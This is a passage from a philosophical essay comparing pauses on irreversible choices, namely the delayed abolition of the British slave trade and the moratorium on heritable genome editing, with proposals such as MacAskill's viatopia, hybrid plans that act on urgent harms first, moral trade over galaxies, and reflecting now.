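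People who think nobody should redesign human nature gain from the pause on heritable genome editing, though they want a permanent ban. People who believe that embryos have a right to life have reasons both to oppose the pause and to support it. They object to embryo testing because clinics discard the affected embryos. Editing might save some of those embryos, but researchers would have to destroy many more to make it safe.

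### What could be undone

In 1792, planters and their allies warned that abolition would be ruinous. Parliament could have reopened the trade if the islands had failed, and Pitt was willing to consider compensation for proven losses, but nobody could undo the deaths and broken families that each voyage caused. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning about forests therefore supported stopping the ships at once, even for a member of Parliament who was unsure which side was right. Dundas treated delay as the cautious choice because he was thinking of the planters' risks.

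Caution is a much better reason to wait in the case of embryo editing. Doctors cannot remove a mistaken edit from every cell of a living child. The danger to humanity is easier to contain, at least while few people are edited. Someone with one edited copy of a gene has a one-half chance of passing it to each child, and could choose an embryo without it. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strongest as a defence of the individual child, and applies to the species only if editing becomes common.

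The people with the most at stake had little say in either case. Parliament heard from planters, slave traders and abolitionists, and Dundas then wanted the planters' assemblies to cooperate before anything changed, but the captives had no say. With embryo editing, families could at least speak for themselves, but scientists' organisations led the summits, and no one could consult the children who would be born from edited embryos.

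### End dates

The Commons' deadline failed because nothing happened automatically when it arrived. A resolution of one House was not a law, so the trade continued until both Houses and the king agreed to stop it. Anyone who profited from the trade needed only to prevent agreement. If the law had banned the trade from 1796 unless Parliament voted to extend it, the planters would have had to win that vote, and the abolitionists could have blocked it.

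Since 2015, the US Congress has used annual spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The ban lapses unless it is renewed, and Congress has renewed it repeatedly. When a House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, the full committee restored it within weeks. An expiry date forces people to decide whether to extend a pause, but they can do so with very little thought.

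The 2015 summit set conditions rather than a date. That makes sense for safety, since nobody knows how long the research will take. "Broad societal consensus" is much vaguer, because the summit did not say who would measure it or how much disagreement it allowed. The plan to rely on the colonial assemblies' cooperation was worse still, since it gave a veto to people who gained from delay. By October 1804, when the government asked what the assemblies had done to improve conditions, only Barbados had attempted even a token law. Jamaica and the Bahamas didn't reply.

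Organisers of a long reflection would also have to choose a default outcome in case people still disagree when it ends. Without one, the decision is left to whoever has more power at that point, but the side favoured by a default could wait out the debate.

A pause that relies mainly on restraint can fail if one scientist ignores it. Thousands of scientists observed the pause on heritable genome editing, but He Jiankui broke it and created three edited children. His punishment may deter others, but it won't help those children if the edits harm them.

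### What people learned while they waited

Parliament implemented none of Dundas's proposals, so the years of delay didn't test whether the islands could maintain their population without new captives. During those years, Haiti became independent, victory at Trafalgar made Britain feel safer, and the United States moved to ban the trade. Campaigners also learned to argue from the national interest. In 1806, they persuaded Parliament to stop British ships from supplying captives to foreign colonies, and then to extend the ban to the whole trade. The historian David Richardson, whom McCarthy quotes, describes the final campaign as "a policy-driven political act rather than a moral one".

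MPs hardly needed the time for moral reflection. Fox and Pitt had already explained in April 1792 why the trade was wrong, and even Dundas agreed. Someone who believes society already knows enough about factory farming could reasonably see the same pattern today. The comparison is weaker for questions on which thoughtful people are undecided, such as whether to fill other galaxies with happy people.

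Scientists learned much more about embryo editing by waiting. In 2020, researchers at Columbia University reported that CRISPR often caused embryos to lose part or all of the chromosome it cut, which made editing embryos look more dangerous. In 2023, British regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease that changes a patient's blood-forming cells but not the genes they pass on to their children. This made embryo editing less necessary for some families.

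These discoveries came from work the pause allowed. Researchers had specific questions, laboratories to study them in and good reasons to publish the answers. There has been less progress on whether parents should be free to edit healthy embryos, or what a more selective society would owe to disabled people. No laboratory result could settle those questions, which are closer to the ones a long reflection would have to answer.

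## Viatopia and other plans that act on urgent harms first

A pause on permanent choices could make an exception for urgent harms. In 1792, Parliament could have stopped the slave ships at once and taken longer to decide how to free the people already enslaved. In the same way, people might now close factory farms and cure diseases while they put off settling other galaxies. MacAskill's recent writing allows for such a plan, and others have begun to sketch one.

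### From the long reflection to viatopia

In *Viatopia*, which Forethought published in January 2026, MacAskill recommends aiming for a viatopia, an intermediate society that is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know which career to choose can still tell that a good education will help. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. Another is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different ideals, anyone may leave, and no community can impose its ideal on the rest.

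A viatopia needn't last long. In the notes to *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), a forum version of the essay, MacAskill suggests that superintelligent AI could do so much thinking that the reflection might take little calendar time. A short reflection would greatly reduce the loss to people now alive. But Stefan Torges's *How long is the long reflection?*, which Forethought published in November 2026, is subtitled "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." If people must live with new values for a while to tell whether they endorse them, humans might still need decades even if AI finished reflecting in an afternoon.

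MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which means choosing an ideal society and heading straight for it. Since Plato's *Republic*, most such ideals have looked rather dystopian to later generations. He also contrasts it with "protopianism", the futurist Kevin Kelly's word for solving the most urgent problems one at a time. This is like climbing in fog by always stepping uphill, which can leave you on a small hill instead of the highest one. MacAskill sees a lot of good in this approach, but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. For example, people may have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security. Someone who always tackles the most urgent problem might speed it up and later regret it.

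MacAskill also formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where "best feasible" means roughly the top 0.01 per cent of how well things could go. Goldstein and Salib (2026) test this definition with an example in *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future. A small group with good morals could seize power, with a 20 per cent chance of creating a society worth 50 per cent of the maximum, or people could keep liberal democracy and be sure of 45 per cent. The coup has an expected value of only 10 per cent, but it offers the only chance of a viatopia. The example is a fair warning about thresholds, but a supporter of viatopia can still reject the coup, because the definition doesn't imply that anyone should maximise the chance of crossing one.

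The definition suits people with suffering-focused views less well. A society might have a 60 per cent chance of the best future, a 30 per cent chance of a worthless one and a 10 per cent chance of one as bad as the best is good. Its expected value would be 60 − 10 = 50 per cent of the maximum, so it would count as a viatopia despite the 10 per cent chance of a terrible future. For someone who wants only to minimise suffering, no outcome is worth more than zero. If the best feasible outcome is −10, half of that is −5, a standard that practically no society could meet. MacAskill accepts that some moral views need a modified definition. For people who don't think value can be measured in numbers, he suggests a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. That version would also serve suffering-focused people better.

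### Who would turn down the useful things

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill proposes a similar list for whole societies: material abundance, knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war, the ability to gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk.

Not everybody wants more abundance. Monks take vows of poverty, and some environmentalists want rich countries to consume less. Animal advocates have a particular reason to worry, since people tend to eat more meat as they grow richer. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought notes that factory farming didn't exist in 1900. Abundance doesn't reliably make people generous either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, but they give away about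 $50 billion.

Knowledge and technology appeal most to people who trust whoever will use them. Tomasik expects humanity to often choose the opposite of what he would, so he has little reason to want it to become more capable. A religious conservative might welcome vaccines but dread tools for redesigning the body.

Hardly anyone objects to preventing war, except people who expect to win. But an authority strong enough to prevent every war might also be strong enough to impose its values, so a religious minority might prefer a weaker authority, even if that made peace less reliable.

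Trade benefits the people who take part, but it can harm others, as the trade in meat harms animals. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Ord pointed out that an outcome can be economically efficient, meaning nobody can gain without somebody else losing, even if one person does very well and eight billion are miserable. Egalitarians would therefore want redistribution as well as trade.

Low catastrophic risk has the widest appeal, because nearly everyone alive would rather not die in a catastrophe. Someone who expects space settlement to cause more suffering than happiness may still be uneasy about making a vast future more likely. Survival also doesn't settle how the future goes. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power can become locked in, so people can greatly affect the long-term future without changing the chance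 of an existential catastrophe.

Most of these objections concern what people would do with the goods, so a society could meet some of them with safeguards. The conditions MacAskill adds to help a society steer itself are more contentious. He wants to keep many options open, but someone who believes God forbids genetic enhancement wants to close that option for good. He also wants debates in which better arguments win over time. Wei Dai replied that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. Wei Dai thinks solving this would take a discovery about how to do philosophy that was so convincing that everyone accepted it, and nobody has made such a discovery.

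### Power, growth and the missing details

Another commenter, David Mathers, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. The teenager example partly answers this, because people can often agree on a useful next step without agreeing on the final goal. But education is useful in almost every career, and it is less clear that any one arrangement of society is equally useful for every moral aim.

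Mathers also noticed that the essay doesn't mention concentration of power. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises an interview published that April in which MacAskill took up the subject. He is "very pro distribution of power", because he thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views and, without equals to argue with, would be less likely to improve them. He compares viatopia to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, which settled how the country would make decisions and left later generations to experiment. But the same convention barred Congress for twenty years from banning the import of slaves, so a founding agreement about process can also prolong an urgent harm.

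MacAskill promised further essays on what a viatopia would look like. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists his work through the end of April 2026, including essays on AI character, international AI projects and population ethics, but none after January has viatopia in its title. In the April interview, he was still asking who should hold power and when to make the major decisions. There is little information about what people would have to give up.

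Goldstein and Salib call both viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning that they sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. If the economy grew by 3 per cent a year, it would be more than 360 times larger after 200 years. A 200-year reflection meant to prepare for radical change would therefore have to block ordinary growth, or the change would come before the reflection ended. They ask how a reflection that allowed growth would differ from the debate that liberal societies have been having for centuries. They see the same problem with asking an AI to reflect on everyone's behalf. Forcing people to obey the AI's conclusions would be illiberal, but if it could only try to persuade people, they might ignore it.

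A defender can answer that a ban on settling other star systems would still allow most of that growth. Goldstein and Salib would oppose even such a ban. They want governments to hand out property rights in space, possibly to whoever arrives first, and expect trade to move the resources to the people who value them most. As evidence, they note that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but their companies don't dominate those markets today.

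Their case is strong where the people affected can buy, sell and vote. They concede that market efficiency is about preferences, so it may not satisfy someone who thinks pleasure is what matters. Market efficiency does even less for chickens, which can't bid for their own freedom. Markets and democracy are therefore not neutral between moral views either, although they have a much better record than any plan to pause irreversible choices for reflection.

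### Acting on some things and waiting on others

Under a hybrid plan, people would act now on aims that many moral views share and defer anything they couldn't undo. In *Viatopia and Buy-In*, Arel (2025) proposes something similar, with faster progress in health, education and material abundance and slower progress in dangerous technologies. Arel expects most people to accept this because they want a good life more than the best possible universe. Charbel Raphael, commenting on viatopia, suggests a "protopia budget" for the most pressing problems, alongside local experiments and a shared long-term aim. In the *William MacAskill* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, MacAskill described the long reflection as starting once people no longer face today's urgent problems, whereas a hybrid plan would let people reflect while still working on those problems.

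The table sorts five examples by what people lose if they wait and what they make permanent if they act.

| Act | Loss from waiting | What becomes permanent | Under a hybrid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending factory farming | Severe suffering among some 221 billion farmed land animals and fish a year | Very little, since people could reopen the farms | Act now |
| Curing disease | Many of the 63 million human deaths a year | Little, unless people stop ageing | Act now, but decide about ageing separately |
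| Intervening in wild nature | Perhaps more suffering than on all farms | Lost species and altered ecosystems | Run small trials, defer large changes |
| Settling other galaxies | Roughly a billionth of the future's value a year, on the total view | Almost everything, once settlers are out of reach | Defer |
| Creating digital minds | Little that most people consider urgent | Minds that it may be wrong to switch off | Defer creating them in large numbers |

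Factory farming is the clearest case for acting early. If closing the farms turned out to be a mistake, a government could let them reopen, but it couldn't undo the suffering of animals kept in farms that should have been closed. Farmers would still bear a loss, and a fair plan would compensate them.

Wild nature is a much harder case. In the 2022 Conversations with Tyler episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked MacAskill whether his views might imply that people should spend a lot of their resources destroying nature, if it contains more bad than good. MacAskill called this "a possible implication". He also said that the world looks a lot better if what matters is satisfying preferences, since most beings want to go on living. Two utilitarians could therefore agree that wild animals matter and disagree about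 whether to clear a forest or plant one. Vets can treat parasites in a single herd and stop if it goes badly, but nobody can easily bring back a predator after wiping it out.

Reversing an act can itself be a serious wrong, as it might be with digital minds. Engineers could delete a million conscious programs in a second, but if those programs wanted to go on existing, deleting them might be mass killing, so it is far easier to wait before creating them.

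### How splitting the decision changes the sums

In the waiting model, someone with 60 per cent confidence in view A should wait if the loss from delay is below 40 and the pause is certain to reveal which view is right. Suppose the loss is 50, and 45 of that comes from urgent harms that would end sooner if people launched the permanent project now. Launching is worth 20 and waiting is worth 60 − 50 = 10, so this person should launch. If people can end those harms without the project, the loss from delay falls to 5. Waiting is then worth 55, which is clearly better than launching.

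When the threshold is 10, it remains the better choice with only a one-in-four chance of learning the answer, but only if urgent work removes nearly all of the 45. If that work removes a share s of the 45, the remaining loss from delay is 50 − 45s. Removing a little over 22 per cent of the urgent harm is enough when learning is certain, while a one-in-four chance requires removing about 89 per cent. A plan that cured human diseases but left the farms open might remove enough harm in the first case but not in the second, depending on how much animals count.

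People can agree that a harm is urgent and still not fund the work to end it. Wiblin's summary of the April interview mentions harms, such as poverty, that many people care about a little but not enough to pay to end on their own. Suppose each dollar spent on ending poverty is worth one cent to each of 1,000 people. Nobody would give a dollar alone for one cent of benefit, but if all 1,000 agree to give a dollar, each gets $10 of benefit for $1. Governments use taxes to pay for streetlights for the same reason. A hybrid plan would probably need a binding way to share costs, and people who don't care about the cause would either have to pay or be allowed to opt out.

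### When the urgent act is permanent

Some acts are both urgent and irreversible, so the plan's two rules conflict. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children. Scientists are developing gene drives, genetic changes that spread themselves through a wild population, which could wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Someone with a person-affecting view would see a strong case for releasing gene drives as soon as they were reasonably safe. A conservationist who thinks people have no right to eliminate a species would want to wait, perhaps forever. Superintelligence raises the same conflict on a larger scale if it turns out to be the only way to cure ageing.

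A pause on irreversible choices could allow exceptions when delay would do serious harm and the permanent effects would be limited. Eradicating mosquitoes seems to qualify, if ecologists find that other species could do without them, but building superintelligence does not seem to, because it might permanently affect everything else. Somebody has to judge the cases in between, and people will disagree about how extensive the permanent effects can be.

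"Shared by many views" is hard to apply because someone has to decide which views to list and how to count them. Suppose the list has five views. Total, negative and preference utilitarians all favour closing factory farms, while a traditional religious view and a libertarian view would leave the decision to farmers. Closure then has the support of three views out of five, but only one out of three if the organisers count the utilitarians as one family.

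Counting people instead of views doesn't avoid the problem, since most people eat meat and the farms would probably stay open. Giving every view a veto would protect minorities, but it would allow only a few acts, such as curing childhood cancer, and some people would refuse even those treatments. The best organisers can do may be to publish their list of views and the weights they give them, then see which decisions change when they alter either. Curing disease would pass under nearly any reasonable list, while closing the cruellest farms would pass under many but not all.

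### Dividing the universe and trading

People might always disagree about space, even if they dealt well with urgent harms. MacAskill has imagined dividing the galaxies equally and letting people trade, and the second half of *Convergence and Compromise* considers when this would work. Ord examined such bargains in *Moral Trade* (2015). In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it.

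People with different moral views could gain enormously by dividing up space. Most people might be happy with a Milky Way full of pleasant, fairly ordinary lives. If total utilitarians took all the other galaxies within reach, both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. People also differ about when they want things, so someone with a person-affecting view could give up distant galaxies in return for more medical research now, which a total utilitarian should be glad to fund.

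Suffering-focused people could bargain with galaxies they don't want to fill. Suppose they own 100 galaxies and total utilitarians own 900. The suffering-focused group offers to hand over its 100 if the total utilitarians adopt safeguards against severe suffering in all 1,000. Suppose also that the safeguards make each galaxy 2 per cent less valuable on the total view. If a galaxy without safeguards is worth one unit, the total utilitarians end up with 1,000 × 0.98 = 980 units instead of 900. The suffering-focused group gets safeguards in every galaxy, which it could not have achieved by keeping its own galaxies empty.

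Such deals are much harder when both sides value every additional galaxy as much as the last and want to do different things with it. Forethought notes that having similar views can make a deal even harder. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, neither has much to offer the other, whereas either could probably make a deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment. Sometimes one project can satisfy two groups. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create a society with both.

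MacAskill's latest theory of population ethics, the "saturation view", would also make bargaining easier. It holds that variety is valuable in itself and that additional lives of the same type add less and less value. People who accepted it would need fewer galaxies to be nearly satisfied. According to Wiblin's summary, its main drawback is that additional suffering of a familiar type also matters only up to a limit, however many beings experience it. Few suffering-focused people could accept such a limit.

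Trade also depends on who has power when it begins. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that if AI concentrates power, fewer value systems will be represented among the people who shape the future. That would leave fewer possible trades. Majority rule can do similar damage if the majority bans something that matters little to them but a lot to a minority. In the galaxies example, the majority might forbid settling beyond the Milky Way just because the idea seemed strange.

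### Threats and deals that cannot wait

The freedom to bargain also makes threats possible. Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob would probably think the world worse than if Alice had never existed. In an ordinary trade, by contrast, either side can refuse and be no worse off.

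Even a few threats could ruin an otherwise good division of the universe. If people spend 99 per cent of their resources on good things and 1 per cent on carrying out threats, and a unit of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, the harm outweighs the good by 100 to 99. Suffering-focused people have the most to fear, because anyone able to create suffering can threaten them. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent threats even if that requires large sacrifices, but isn't sure that every group would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them. Dividing the universe without such a system could therefore be worse for suffering-focused people than leaving most of it empty.

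The timing of a bargain also matters, because total utilitarians could get a better deal before a long pause than after it. Most people bargaining today might get nearly all they want from a comfortable life, and would leave distant galaxies to those who care about them. After centuries of growth, people might be so rich that they want galaxies too.

Some deals are possible only while the future is uncertain. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares them to insurance against lightning, which has to be bought before the house is struck. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of becoming powerful enough to control everything. If each values half the universe almost as much as all of it, both gain by agreeing now to share. Once one country has pulled ahead, it has little reason to share. In a scenario from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI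 Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, the losers "end up empty-handed".

A binding agreement to share the universe is itself permanent, which is a problem for any plan that defers permanent choices. Such an agreement also helps some people more than others. A total utilitarian who values galaxies equally gains nothing from exchanging an even chance of all of them for a guaranteed half, while people with more modest aims gain a lot. One sensible compromise would be to guarantee every group a minimum share early and leave the rest undecided. Nobody would then risk losing everything during the reflection, and most of the universe would still be available when it ended.

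### Reflecting now

These plans assume that society can organise a good period of reflection, or at least keep the important choices open. Vinding doubts this in *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world*, where he calls the belief that we can choose to create a long reflection a possible case of the illusion of control. He thinks civilisation will probably follow its immediate interests, and that even if a long reflection began, people might never agree, or malevolent people might take it over. Trying to bring one about also takes effort away from preventing the worst outcomes, so he thinks people should do their reflecting now.

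He doesn't want altruists to stop acting in the meantime. They don't need more research to know that factory farming is bad, and they learn things from practical work that they can't learn from thinking alone. But he thinks they reflect too little, partly because visible action makes them look and feel helpful. They may also discover a consideration that shows an apparently good act to be harmful, as someone who restores forests might after reading Tomasik on wild animals.

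Vinding suggests that a person with a 40-year altruistic career spend at least one year studying fundamental values, another studying which problems matter most and a third studying how to solve them. The year on values is 2.5 per cent of the career, and the same share of a million-year future would be 25,000 years, so his proportions would support a long reflection. For humanity, though, he asks only for at least a few years focused mainly on such research, which people could start without creating a world government or banning interstellar travel.

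This approach avoids most of the losses a pause would cause, but also gives up most of the protection. If a company launches self-copying probes while Vinding's readers are studying ethics, their conclusions will come too late. Reflecting now is therefore a poor substitute for an achievable ban on launches, but it is a good precaution if no ban can be achieved.

Starting with extreme suffering wouldn't be neutral either. Vinding thinks altruists should first ask whether anything can outweigh it, a question he believes they avoid because it is so dark. He is probably right that they neglect the question. But if the order in which people meet moral arguments affects what they come to value, as Gloor suspects, starting there would favour Vinding's own view, just as starting with trillions of happy lives would favour the total view.
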